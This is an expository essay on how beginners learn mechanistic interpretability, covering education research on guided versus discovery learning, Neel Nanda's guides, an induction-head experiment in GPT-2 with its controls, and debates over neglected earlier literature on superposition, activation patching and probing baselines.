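# Learning Interpretability Through Early Hands-On Projects

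## Top-down teaching and the evidence on learning by doing

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal weights and activations produce its outputs. Weights are the numbers that a network learns in training and then keeps. An activation is a number, or list of numbers, that the network computes while processing a particular input. Much of the research is on transformers, the design behind current language models, which consists of layers of attention heads (components that move information from one position in a text to another) and small feed-forward networks. Researchers also study toy models, which are very small networks, often trained on an artificial task, that are simple enough to examine in detail.

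A newcomer to interpretability can spend the first few months reading, starting with linear algebra and moving through machine learning and the theory of transformers to research papers. Alternatively, they can learn a few basics and run a small experiment on a real model within weeks. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda has recommended something close to the second approach in guides for beginners since 2022. Critics have answered that people who skip the literature end up reinventing known results, but that criticism mostly concerns what a researcher must read before claiming something new, not how a beginner learns fastest. Teachers of mathematics, science and medicine were debating how beginners learn fastest decades before interpretability research on language models began, and they have run controlled experiments on it.

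### The whole game

In machine learning, an influential case for starting with practice came from fast.ai, a free course in deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) that Jeremy Howard and Rachel Thomas launched in 2016. They objected to teaching material that opened with theorems about the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, and never showed working code. Their students run a complete, state-of-the-art network on a practical problem in the first lesson, within half an hour by fast.ai's account. They learn what is inside the network afterwards.

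Howard moves from high-level tools to the details by removing one layer of tooling at a time. His lesson on recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and carry a running summary forward, starts with a three-line model that uses a high-level library. He then rebuilds the architecture in a lower-level framework that runs the arithmetic on graphics chips, and finally in plain Python. By then the students face all the detail that the library had hidden, but they already know what the model is for and what a working version does. Top-down teaching in this sense still includes the fundamentals but postpones them. When a student turns out to need matrix multiplication, fast.ai sends them to Khan Academy to learn it.

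Howard and Thomas took their vocabulary from David Perkins, an education professor at Harvard. In an interview with Hough (2009), *Let the Games Begin*, Perkins recalled that as a child he played baseball badly but always knew what a hit was worth and how the parts of the game fitted together. He complained that school mathematics is often like batting practice for children who have never seen a game. They can compute, but they struggle to tell whether a problem calls for adding or multiplying. He calls the habit of teaching the pieces separately and putting off the whole "elementitis", and teaching information about a subject instead of how to do it "aboutitis". A newcomer who reads interpretability papers for half a year without opening a model is probably more at risk of aboutitis than elementitis.

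fast.ai's other source was Paul Lockhart, a mathematician turned schoolteacher, whose essay *A Mathematician's Lament* imagines a world in which children may not hear or play music until they have spent more than a decade on notation. Mathematics teaching, Lockhart says, already works like that.

These arguments rely on analogies that make the conclusion look slightly stronger than it is. A child who joins a baseball game has usually watched others play, and an adult is often there to correct the child's grip. Thomas's own history is closer to an aspiring researcher's situation. She excelled at problem sets and exams, earned a doctorate in mathematics, and then found that she had learned to solve problems other people gave her but not to find and scope her own. This is one person's testimony, but most exams don't test the ability she found she lacked.

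### Running into walls

Justin Skycak, who teaches mathematics and is helping to build a sequence of machine-learning courses, makes the bottom-up objection most directly in *Bottom-Up Versus Top-Down Arguments in Machine Learning Education*. He thinks the debate keeps repeating itself because people disagree about what it means to know machine learning. For some, it means finishing a routine project with an off-the-shelf library. Others think it requires theorems, and will point a beginner to a textbook of nearly 2,200 pages. Skycak's own standard is between these two. He thinks a person should be able to read and implement research papers and adapt the methods to new uses.

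Skycak advises that learner to plan top-down and study bottom-up. Working backwards from the goal shows which fields matter (calculus, linear algebra, probability and statistics) and which can wait (abstract algebra, number theory), but it is a poor way to learn the material. For example, backpropagation computes how each weight should change during training. A student who tries to understand it without having studied calculus asks what the curly "d" means, then why to multiply the derivatives together, then how to find a derivative at all. The student is in effect writing a calculus syllabus without knowing calculus, and cannot see the gaps in it. On the way back up to backpropagation, the student keeps getting stuck on missing prerequisites, and Skycak thinks most people eventually give up.

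Skycak has a stake in the answer, and his evidence is thin. He cites several years of teaching high-school students, one of whom won first prize in a national science competition, but this is little evidence about the average learner. He also prints a letter from a self-taught programmer who left high school early, began with fast.ai, discovered that understanding how models work required mathematics, and went back to algebra and worked up through calculus to statistics. The programmer concluded that one needs both approaches. Supporters of either approach could cite this story, because the programmer did get stuck without the mathematics, but only after making progress with the top-down course.

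The two positions are closer than their slogans suggest. Skycak recommends projects for combining and extending knowledge, and in *Top-down's fine for playing around* he grants that playing with libraries is good for curiosity. But he argues that a project is an inefficient place to meet an idea for the first time, because beginners are easily overwhelmed. He draws on psychology, particularly the finding he presents in *Introduction to the Expertise Reversal Effect*, that the teaching methods most effective for experts are the least effective for beginners.

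### What the experiments compared

The standard reference for the case against minimally guided teaching is Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006), *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*. Their argument starts from working memory, which holds whatever people are consciously thinking about. It has room for about seven new items, or perhaps only four, and people can probably process no more than two or three at once. These limits don't apply to familiar material, which people retrieve from long-term memory. A novice searching for the solution to an unfamiliar problem uses working memory on the search and has little left for learning the pattern behind the solution, so on this account people can solve problems for a long time and learn almost nothing.

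Their best evidence is the worked-example effect. In experiments from the 1980s, algebra students who studied solved problems learned more than students who solved equivalent problems themselves, and later researchers repeated the result with many kinds of learners and material. The advantage shrinks as learners gain knowledge, and then reverses, which is the expertise reversal effect that Skycak relies on. A recent meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod combined 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, learners with little prior knowledge did better with high support by d = 0.505, while those with a lot of prior knowledge did better with low support. The measure d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations; researchers conventionally call 0.2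 small and 0.5 medium.

The 2006 review also reports Clark's finding that when students could choose between versions of the same course, less able students who chose the less guided version tended to enjoy it but learn less from it. This is a problem for anyone who chooses a study method by how it feels. A computing educator writing in Communications of the ACM found this whole literature unintuitive, because programming seems like the obvious way to learn to program.

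However, the review is selective in the studies it discusses, and it treats discovery learning, problem-based learning and inquiry learning as more or less the same thing, even though a medical student in a supervised group gets much more help than a child alone with some apparatus. Kirschner and colleagues also draw unexpected support from Perkins, citing a 1991 article in which he looked at the evidence from instructional technology and concluded that learners need more than minimal guidance. His "whole game" evidently allowed for a fair amount of coaching.

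In *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?*, Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues (2011) pooled 164 studies, analyzing assisted and unassisted discovery learning separately. In 108 of the studies, one group had to discover the material without guidance or feedback while another received explicit teaching. The discovery group learned less (d = −0.38, 95% confidence interval −0.50 to −0.25). The deficit was smaller for adults (−0.26) and larger when the other group had worked examples (−0.63). There was no reliable deficit for computer skills.

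The other 56 studies looked at discovery with help, in the form of regular feedback, support at each stage, or prompts asking learners to explain what they were doing. The discovery groups did better than the alternatives by d = 0.30 (0.15 to 0.44) overall and by 0.64 in computer skills. Adults gained more than children. Compared with worked examples alone, assisted discovery had no measurable advantage (0.06). The effect was 0.50 for guided discovery, but −0.15 when learners were merely asked to generate rules or answers. These detailed figures are less reliable than the overall ones because Alfieri and colleagues had to treat several comparisons from the same participants as independent.

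In other experiments, all students get instruction and only its timing varies. Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur pooled 53 such studies in 2021. Some students attempted problems on a concept before being taught it, usually failed, and then had the lesson; others had the lesson and then did problems. Trying first improved conceptual understanding and transfer to new problems by 0.36 standard deviations (0.20 to 0.51) and made no difference to procedural skill. The benefit rose with students' age, and the youngest children did slightly better with the lesson first. The benefit was also larger when the teacher built the lesson on the students' own failed attempts, so failing first seems to help mainly when the teacher goes over those attempts afterwards.

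These results also call for caution, because Kapur developed the method, known as productive failure, and the search for studies started from papers that cited his own. Nearly three quarters of the comparisons involved mathematics or physics, and about half were non-randomised comparisons of whole classes that often differed in more than the order of teaching. Sinha and Kapur also give an estimate of 0.87 after correcting for publication bias, but 0.36 is the safer number because the correction uses only statistically significant results, which tend to be the large ones. *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021) describes a university course that provides even weaker evidence. About 60 percent of its students took up optional problems before five key lectures each semester, and their success rate was 20 percent higher than the usual 55 percent. But students who volunteer for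 extra work are presumably more likely to pass anyway.

The two camps have since moved closer, though the debate was sometimes heated. In 2022 Sweller, Kirschner and two colleagues accused science-education policy of ignoring the evidence for direct instruction. De Jong, Lazonder and colleagues (2023) replied in *Let's talk evidence* that guided inquiry gives better conceptual knowledge, citing a meta-analysis of 72 studies in which guidance improved the results of inquiry by half a standard deviation. They agreed that the literature does not support pure discovery, that students need some prior knowledge before investigating, and that direct teaching is probably best for facts and simple procedures. In *Response to De Jong et al.'s (2023) paper "Let's talk evidence"*, Sweller, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued that novices should get full explanations and demonstrations, followed by increasingly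 independent problem-solving, and they had no objection to others calling this a mixture. By 2025 de Jong, Georgiou and colleagues were working out how to use the principles of direct instruction in inquiry lessons, in *Why not have the best of both worlds?*

Researchers still disagree about whether instruction should come before or after learners try problems themselves. Sweller and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which giving instruction first worked better for complex material, meaning material whose parts a learner has to consider all at once. Sinha and Kapur mention the same work and accept that complexity may limit their result. A transformer seems complex in this sense because every layer works on the output of earlier layers, so a beginner has reason to see at least one explanation of the architecture before trying to work anything out alone.

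### From the classroom to a first experiment

A coding tutorial with solutions counts as assisted discovery, even if the learner works alone, because the writer has already split the task into pieces small enough to hold in mind. The learner attempts a piece, tests it, and opens the solution if the test fails. The solution then serves as a worked example of the step that caused the trouble. Sinha and Kapur favour roughly the same order, with an attempt before instruction, though in a tutorial the cycle takes only minutes. The tutorial stops working this way if the learner never checks the solutions or opens them before making an attempt.

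Starting with an empty notebook, a language model and a vague question is a very different exercise. The beginner must choose what to measure, write the code and judge the result, with nobody to point out mistakes. Broken code usually crashes, and this feedback may be part of why computer skills did comparatively well in the studies. But a badly designed experiment can run without an error message. For example, a beginner might change one activation, see the model's answer change, and conclude that this activation stores the answer, when changing any other activation by the same amount might have had the same effect.

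Psychologists have studied a similar mistake in children, who often change several things at once and then cannot tell which one mattered. David Klahr, whose work Alfieri and colleagues discuss, argues for teaching children directly how to avoid it, because handling the materials does not reveal the mistake. Sinha and Kapur's data tend to support direct teaching for general skills like this. But De Jong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which lessons that stated the rule did no better than lessons that did not (0.58 against 0.65). Having someone notice when a control is missing may matter more than how the learner picked up the idea of a control.

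It is hard to say how far these findings apply to adults learning to do research. Many of the participants were schoolchildren, and many of the interventions lasted hours or days. The adults in these studies rarely had skills as uneven as those of the typical newcomer to interpretability, who may be an expert programmer but a novice about attention heads. For such a person, expertise reversal would suggest full solutions for the exercises on attention and much less help with the Python. Howard and Thomas fear that students will quit because the fundamentals bore them, while Skycak fears that they will quit in frustration without the fundamentals. Test scores from compulsory classes cannot show which happens more often among people studying alone in their spare time.

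The largest gap is in what the studies were trying to teach. Kirschner and colleagues argue that practising a discipline is different from learning it, and that schools go wrong when they make novices imitate scientists. That warning is fair when the aim is to learn established physics. De Jong and colleagues distinguish inquiry as a means of learning concepts from inquiry as the thing to be learned, and the two camps have mainly argued about the first. A person who hopes to do interpretability research also needs to learn inquiry itself, including how to choose a question, notice that a result is too good to be true, and decide when to drop a project. Thomas found that years of success at set problems had not taught her to find her own, and none of these meta-analyses measured whether early projects would have.

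## 2022: the first guides and a first experiment

At the end of 2022 Neel Nanda published a guide to getting started in mechanistic interpretability, to go with a code library, tutorial videos and a long list of unsolved problems. According to the podcast AXRP, he had left an interpretability job at Anthropic to do independent research and write teaching material. He later joined DeepMind. Beginners who followed the guide worked through tutorials with solutions before writing their own code in an empty notebook.

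Nanda's main rule was to spend at least a third of the time writing code and playing with the insides of models, because interpretability gives fast feedback. In much of machine learning, an experiment requires training a model, which can take hours or days. Interpretability studies a model that already exists, so someone who knows the basics can run a simple experiment on a small model in minutes and loses little time on a wrong guess. Nanda also saw no sharp line between reading and research, since he thought the best way to understand a paper was to load the model it studied and test the basic claims.

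### Basics, then a choice of routes

The guide did have prerequisites, which Nanda and Smith list in *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*: linear algebra, basic probability, calculus up to the chain rule, and some Python. They keep the list short and think most people "wildly overestimate the actual core skills required". The approach resembles fast.ai's, though this doesn't show that Nanda got it from there. He and Smith mention the fast.ai course only as a good introduction that takes more effort than necessary, and recommend a video by Andrej Karpathy instead.

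Nanda gave each stage a test for when to move on, so that people wouldn't keep preparing forever. The test for general machine learning was to write and train a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The test for the tools was to work through a tutorial by Callum McDougall, compare answers, and understand 80 percent of the solutions. He deliberately kept these tests easy, and wrote that learners who were in doubt should move on to interpretability and come back if they noticed a gap. He made an exception for the transformer, which he wanted people to understand deeply. He and Smith suggested writing GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch in a template notebook with automatic tests.

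Nanda suggested three routes for learners who had covered the basics. The first was to pick a paper, replicate its claims in code while reading it, and then extend it, perhaps by checking whether the result holds in another model. This was his default for anyone undecided. The second was to take a problem from his list, which he considered a less gentle way in. The third was to read around the field while still writing code, and try to understand a few papers well enough to produce a blog post, a talk or a small replication. He advised anyone stuck on one route for several weeks to try another for a few days.

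Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* is a series of posts sorted by topic, and the getting-started guide is its first entry. One problem is to find out whether a three-layer model corrects mistakes that a two-layer model makes when continuing repeated text, such as carrying on past the full stop where the repetition probably ends. Nanda graded the problems by difficulty and told newcomers to choose an A or a B, because they would badly misjudge what should be easy. A reader later compiled a *spreadsheet for 200 concrete problems in interpretability*, partly to help people avoid duplicating each other's work.

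Nanda's *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* was for people with only a weekend. He wrote it for a hackathon run by the group Apart Research, and told participants to watch an hour-long video on transformers, skim a demonstration notebook, copy it, find an appealing problem and start, looking up everything else when they got stuck. This is close to the minimally guided learning that did badly in the experiments that Kirschner and Alfieri reviewed, although the copied code provides some guidance. Nanda told people who chose to study small language models not to expect to finish anything, and said that a weekend spent only on learning would still be a success.

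### Fifty random tokens, twice

TransformerLens makes such quick experiments possible. Nanda wrote the library because, after leaving Anthropic, he found the open-source tools for looking inside models frustrating. It lets users load a model, record every activation during a run, and change any of them partway through with a few lines of Python. Its *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* contains an experiment that makes a good first project because it is short and has a known answer.

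Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The learner draws 50 tokens at random, repeats them in the same order, and runs the model on all 100. At each position, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. A model that guessed uniformly would give each token a probability of 1/50,257, so its loss would be ln 50,257, or about 10.8 nats, at every position.

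The tokens in the first copy are random, so a model can't predict them and the loss should be high. In the second copy, a model could predict every token after the first by finding where the current token occurred before and checking what followed it. Nanda averaged the loss over ten such sequences and saw it drop steeply at the halfway point. In The Inside View's interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he called this "kind of wild", because random tokens are so unlike the training text.

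The figure of 10.8 is only a rough estimate of GPT-2's loss on the first copy. GPT-2 does not guess uniformly, because it learned from real text, and according to the documentation of Penzai, another library for examining models, Google's Gemma model tends to get confused by uniformly random tokens. Nanda's code also draws from only 9,000 of the 50,257 tokens, and guessing uniformly among those 9,000 would give a loss of 9.1 nats. It is safer to compare GPT-2's loss on the second copy with its loss on the first.

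The next step is to find the heads responsible. At each position, an attention head spreads a total weight of one over that position and the earlier ones, which determines how much information it takes from each. Suppose that token 51, the first of the second copy, is "cat". Then token 1 was also "cat", and the token to predict is the one at position 2. At position 51, a useful head would put much of its weight on position 2, which is 49 places back. So the learner averages the weight that each of the 144 heads puts 49 places back, and plots the averages as a grid. Head 5 in layer 5 (counting from zero) scores extremely highly.

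A head that does this is called an induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain that it depends on a second head in an earlier layer, which copies into each position some information about the previous token. The position after the first "cat" then contains the information that the previous token was "cat", and the induction head searches for that information. Their definition of an induction head is also stricter than the one used for the grid. The head must attend to the right place, and its output must make the token there a more likely prediction. The average weight measures only where a head attends.

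The notebook is now a little out of date. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) introduced TransformerBridge, a new way of loading models that works with 48 architectures, while version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, the old code still runs and the commands for recording and changing activations are the same. But by default, the new loader skips some adjustments to the weights that the old one made. These adjustments don't alter the model's predictions, but they move a constant part of each head's output elsewhere, so zeroing a head can give a slightly different loss under the two loaders.

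### Switching the heads off

A head may attend to the right position and still contribute nothing to the prediction. To test this, the learner sets the activations of the highest-scoring heads to zero, runs the same tokens again, and measures the loss on the second copy. The loss should rise if those heads do the copying. Disabling only head 5 in layer 5 may change little, since other high-scoring heads can still copy the tokens.

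A rise in loss is weak evidence on its own, as an example in the same notebook shows. To demonstrate the command, Nanda disables an arbitrary head in the first attention layer while the model reads one ordinary sentence, and the loss rises from 4.0 to 5.5. This increase doesn't show that the head was responsible for understanding the sentence. (The notebook's text says it disables head 7, but the code disables head 8.) The learner therefore needs a comparison, such as disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. The learner can also compare the loss on the two copies. The first copy has almost no repeats for an induction head to use, so disabling the right heads should raise the loss on the second copy much more than on the first.

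Zeroing is also a crude intervention, because later layers may never have received an output of exactly zero from a head. In a weekend tutorial from the winter of 2022, StefanHex, then a participant in the MATS fellowship for new AI safety researchers, avoids zeroing for this reason and uses activation patching, which replaces an activation with the one from a run on a slightly different text. The tutorial's text mentions Alex Hart and then repeats "Alex", so the model should predict "Hart". StefanHex patches in activations from a version with the surname Carroll and records where this flips the answer. In GPT-2 the effect is spread over several layers. It is much clearer in a two-layer model, where most of it comes from one head that marks the previous token and another that copies the surname. Toy models were a standard recommendation for beginners at the time, though Nanda has since become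 less keen on them.

### Shuffling the second copy

Even if the loss falls in the second copy and rises again when the heads are turned off, much of the fall may occur simply because the model gives a higher probability to any token that has already appeared, regardless of order. A model could learn to do this because real text often repeats words. To test for it, the learner shuffles the second copy, which keeps the same 50 tokens but destroys the sequence.

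Under the dull explanation, a model could remove well over half of the original loss of 10.8 nats without using the order of the tokens. If it assigned equal probability to each of the 50 tokens it had seen, its loss would be ln 50, or 3.9 nats. If it also ruled out each token once it had reappeared, its loss would be ln *k* with *k* tokens left, which averages about 3.0 nats over the whole copy.

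| Strategy | Loss on an exact second copy | Loss on a shuffled second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess uniformly from the vocabulary | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Guess among the 50 tokens already seen | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| The same, crossing off tokens as they recur | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Predict what followed the token last time | near 0 after the first token | very high |

A fall in loss from 11 to 4 does not by itself show that a model has an induction head. If the loss falls as far on the shuffled copy as on the exact one, the model is only giving higher probability to tokens it has already seen. If the loss gets close to zero on the exact copy but not on the shuffled one, the model is using the order of the tokens. The size of the gap needs careful interpretation, because induction heads push the model towards the wrong token on a shuffled copy. Disabling them there should not raise the loss and might lower it,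 which the learner can check in a minute.

Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022) ran almost exactly this control in *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, using lists of nouns in a short story. A character writes down ten words, has a coffee, and reads the list again. They measured surprisal, which is the loss in different units. When the second list was identical to the first, GPT-2's surprisal was 2 percent of its value on the first list. It was 58 percent when the same nouns came in a new order, and 96 percent when the nouns were entirely new. Repeating the nouns therefore lowered surprisal even in a new order, but keeping the order accounted for most of the remaining drop. When Armeni and colleagues scrambled the weights that determine which tokens the attention heads attend to, most of the benefit disappeared, and the model did no better on repeated lists than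 on reordered ones.

The result also depended on training. A model with the same architecture, trained on much less text, scored 88 percent on repeated lists, 92 percent on reordered ones and 99 percent on new ones. A learner who happened to pick that model could reasonably have concluded that order hardly mattered.

Another dull explanation is that head 5 attends 49 places back whatever the text. Nanda rules this out in the notebook by changing the block length to 20 tokens, which makes the same head attend 19 places back. The learner can also try a one-layer model, in which Olsson and colleagues say induction heads do not occur. TransformerLens includes several, and switching to one means changing one name in the code. These small models need a special token at the start of the text and will probably give nonsense without it. A one-layer model might still favour tokens it has seen, but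 its loss on the exact and shuffled copies should be about the same.

### What a learner gets from it

Nanda wrote in the 2022 guide that the most common mistake of junior researchers was to build an elaborate explanation for behaviour that looked complex and miss a simple one. He told them to check first whether a few basic mechanisms could explain the behaviour, such as copying, induction, and predicting the next token from the current one alone. The advice is easy to agree with, but it means more to someone who has watched a convincing curve fall, worked out that most of the fall needs no induction, and had to devise a test. In the Inside View interview, Nanda recommended having at least two hypotheses before starting, since it is hard to notice a surprise without first expecting something.

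Some of the lessons are smaller. For example, a learner who writes 50 instead of 49 gets no error message. The code then picks out heads that attend to the earlier copy of the *same* token. Such heads also exist (StefanHex found one), so the grid looks just as convincing, but checking it against the published answer exposes the mistake. The exercise is somewhat slower than advertised. The code runs in minutes, but Wang, in *Find the induction heads in GPT-2*, reports that a similar exercise took about eight hours, which is still only a day's work, and that most of this time went on the course material explaining it.

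The exercise shows only part of how models copy text. Random tokens force a model to copy one token at a time, but models can also copy familiar words as units of meaning. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, a paper from Northeastern University, reports that disabling the token-copying heads in Llama-2-7b ruins the model's copying of nonsense but barely affects its copying of English words. A single repeat also hides differences between heads. Saanum (2025) repeated a phrase from *Richard III* seven times and found that one induction head attended mostly to the latest copy, another mostly to the first, and a third roughly equally to all of them. Finding induction heads in GPT-2 also provides little evidence for the larger claim of Olsson and colleagues, that such heads might be responsible for most of a model's ability to learn from its context. They had strong causal evidence for this in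 small models without feed-forward layers, but mainly correlations in large ones.

The exercise also leaves out most of what makes research hard. Someone else chose the question, the model and the measurement, and knew that the answer would be interesting. It doesn't prompt the learner to check whether anyone has done it before. Thinking of the shuffled copy unaided would be an achievement for a beginner, but Armeni and colleagues had published theirs in October 2022 as a study of short-term memory, and academics had been examining attention heads for years before that.

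## 2023 to 2024: the case for reading the literature first

In 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT who posts online as scasper, objected to advice he had often heard in AI safety, that junior researchers should dive into projects rather than read much of the literature. He agreed that nothing replaces experience on projects. But he thought that researchers who ignore work outside their own circle become insular and develop blind spots, and that AI safety researchers had already reinvented, renamed or repeated a good deal of existing work. He did not say whose advice he meant. Nanda's 2022 guide would fit the description only partly, since its default route was to replicate a published paper.

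Casper had helped write a survey of methods for looking inside neural networks, and he used it to show how narrow the AI safety community's interests were. One of its 21 subsections covered circuits, the groups of connected components that many mechanistic interpretability researchers look for. AI safety researchers had done a significant part of the work in only four subsections. This count is rough because it depends on how he and his coauthors divided up the field, but it gives some idea of what a newcomer would miss by reading only AI safety forums.

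### Two communities studying the same models

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, explain how this separation came about. Natural language processing (NLP) researchers were publishing analyses of language networks' internals by 2016. They held their first dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and by 2020 the field's main conference had a track for such work. They studied single neurons, attention patterns, and what information a classifier could read from a network's activations.

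Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his research on image networks from work on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a network's output. Most interpretability work in computer vision used saliency maps at the time, and Olah's approach of working out how neurons combine into circuits was new to the field. But in 2021 the researchers around him turned to language models, where the NLP community was already pursuing similar goals with similar methods.

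Many of the people who joined them came from outside NLP, or outside machine learning altogether, and often joined because they worried about existential risk from AI. Until the middle of 2023 they shared most of their work on forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and some opposed publishing because it might speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Many NLP researchers therefore didn't know the community existed, and its members may have taken the researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that popular tutorials and guides often begin the literature on language models in 2021 or 2022, which leaves out about five years of work. Two of their three examples, from 2023 and 2024, involve Nanda.

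Both have published in the older field, and much of their evidence for the clash consists of complaints on social media. Still, they credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular. They also say that earlier studies had described predictable heads one at a time, and that the work on induction heads went further by explaining how pairs of heads interact. A learner who starts by finding induction heads in GPT-2 is therefore starting with something that was new in 2021 and 2022.

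### Superposition and entanglement

Casper's most detailed example is about neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts. Olah and colleagues called these neurons "polysemantic" in 2020. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping patterns of activation.

Casper found several earlier versions of these ideas. In 1989 Thorpe studied how a representation can hold more concepts than it has dimensions, under the name "distributed coding". Bengio and colleagues described the "entanglement" of representations across neurons in 2012, and by 2022 there was enough research on the subject for a survey. In 2016 Arora and colleagues even used the word "polysemous" for words with several meanings and "superposition" for the vectors that represent them. Olah and colleagues mentioned the work on entanglement in 2020 but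 cited none of it, although Casper thought a 2022 paper from the same circle did much better.

According to Casper, the new vocabulary left two groups working on the same problem under different names. He said the difference in terms had confused and limited him. He also thought researchers on entanglement had found useful ways to train networks that are easier to interpret, while AI safety researchers had not. For example, when Anthropic researchers designed a layer in 2022 whose neurons compete to be active, they said little about earlier networks with similar competition, such as AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012.

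A commenter replied that research groups often have different names for similar ideas, that this can be helpful because each group brings its own perspective, and that almost any paper looks less original in hindsight. The commenter wanted to see an older paper that made the same points with very similar experiments. Casper did not name one, but answered that his complaint went beyond missing citations, because the 2017 and 2020 papers had started a line of research that caused confusion and redundant work.

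Superposition and entanglement also differ slightly. Suppose two neurons represent two concepts, and the first concept activates them as (1, 1) and the second as (1, −1). This representation is entangled because neither neuron stands for one concept, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates the concepts completely. If the two neurons represent three concepts, the concepts are in superposition, and no rotation can give each one its own axis. Of the older ideas, Thorpe's seems the closest to superposition. Olah's group would have found methods and comparisons in the literature on entanglement, but probably not the whole idea.

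Another commenter defended reinvention. They argued that a new framing can make an old idea usable, because people don't absorb everything they read, and that working something out teaches a general skill that reading the answer doesn't. Casper accepted that some reframing is productive but didn't think this case was. The defence works better for learners than for authors, since a learner who rederives a known idea has done a good exercise.

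### Activation patching before 2022

In a 2022 guide to the field, Nanda credited activation patching, the technique in StefanHex's tutorial, to that year's paper on ROME, a method for editing facts in language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two groups had used the technique on neural networks in 2020. They also find it odd that Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic interpretability but not ROME, which relies on it.

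*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) investigated which neurons and attention heads carry gender bias. Suppose a model assigns "she" a higher probability than "he" after "The nurse said that". The researcher replaces "nurse" with "man", runs the model again, and records what one attention head computes. The researcher then puts that value into the head while running the original sentence, to see how much of the bias passes through the head. This is the head's *indirect effect*. The researcher can also change the word to "man" while holding the head at its value for "nurse". This gives the *direct effect*, the part of the bias that reaches the output by other routes.

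*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, puts both measurements into one formula:

bias with the text from one version and the head's value from the other ÷ bias in the normal run

A ratio of 1 means the swap made no difference. Vig and colleagues found that a small part of the network produced most of the bias, and that some components amplified it while others reduced it. This is useful to know for someone who patches heads one at a time and adds up the results, because the combined effect of several heads may differ from the sum.

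A reader who first learned of the technique from ROME could still use it correctly. The wrong attribution mainly deprived the earlier researchers of credit, and it made their distinction between direct and indirect effects harder to find.

The other group, Geiger and colleagues, later developed causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple account of a task correctly summarises what the parts of a network do. A commenter on Casper's post asked whether the developers of causal scrubbing, a 2022 method for testing explanations of networks, had overlooked this theory. One of the developers replied that they had known it well and considered their method importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it. A missing citation is therefore weak evidence that researchers haven't read something, though a newcomer who learns the field from the causal scrubbing post will still miss the earlier work.

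### Probes without a baseline

Older work on probes matters more to beginners, because without knowing it they can easily misread their own experiments. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to test whether some information can be read from them. Suppose a learner wants to know whether a certain layer represents parts of speech. They record the activation for each word in thousands of sentences, train a probe to predict whether the word is a noun, a verb or something else, and get 97 percent right on new sentences. They could easily misread this result as proof that the layer represents grammar.

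The probe may instead have memorized words and their parts of speech. It can usually identify the word "walk" from its activation, so it can learn from its training examples that "walk" is a verb without using any information about the word's role in the sentence. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses this example to explain why accuracy alone is not enough.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the problem. In a *control task*, the researcher assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "walk" might always count as a preposition. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy of the same type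 of probe trained on the random ones.

They tried this on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from before transformers took over, with 45 parts of speech:

| Probe | Accuracy on real labels (%) | Accuracy on random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

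The three probes look equally good on the real labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise almost any labelling of the vocabulary. On a harder task, predicting which other word each word depends on grammatically, that type of probe did slightly better with random labels (93.0 percent) than with real ones (92.3 percent). Dropout, then the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, did not reliably help.

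A learner without a control could also pick the wrong layer. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make it easier to tell which word is present.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects to control tasks because their random labels make them unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best possible probe is a lookup table. High accuracy on the control task therefore shows that a probe could have memorised the answers, not that it did so on the real task. An extra check would be to test the probe only on words like "love", since a lookup table would get some of their uses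 wrong.

The method also depends on the same words appearing in both the training and the test data. If a learner probes whole sentences for sentiment and gives each sentence its own random label, the probe will do no better than chance on new sentences, however much it has memorised. A better baseline in that case is to train the same probe on activations from a network with random weights. NLP researchers learned to value this comparison because, as Saphra and Wiegreffe recount, many early probing methods seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones.

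Even a selective probe shows only that information is present, and the model may never use it. By 2021, NLP researchers had a test for whether the model does, called amnesic probing. The researcher removes the component of each activation along the direction the probe found, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, the model was probably relying on something in that direction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that no change is harder to interpret, because the model may have the same information elsewhere.

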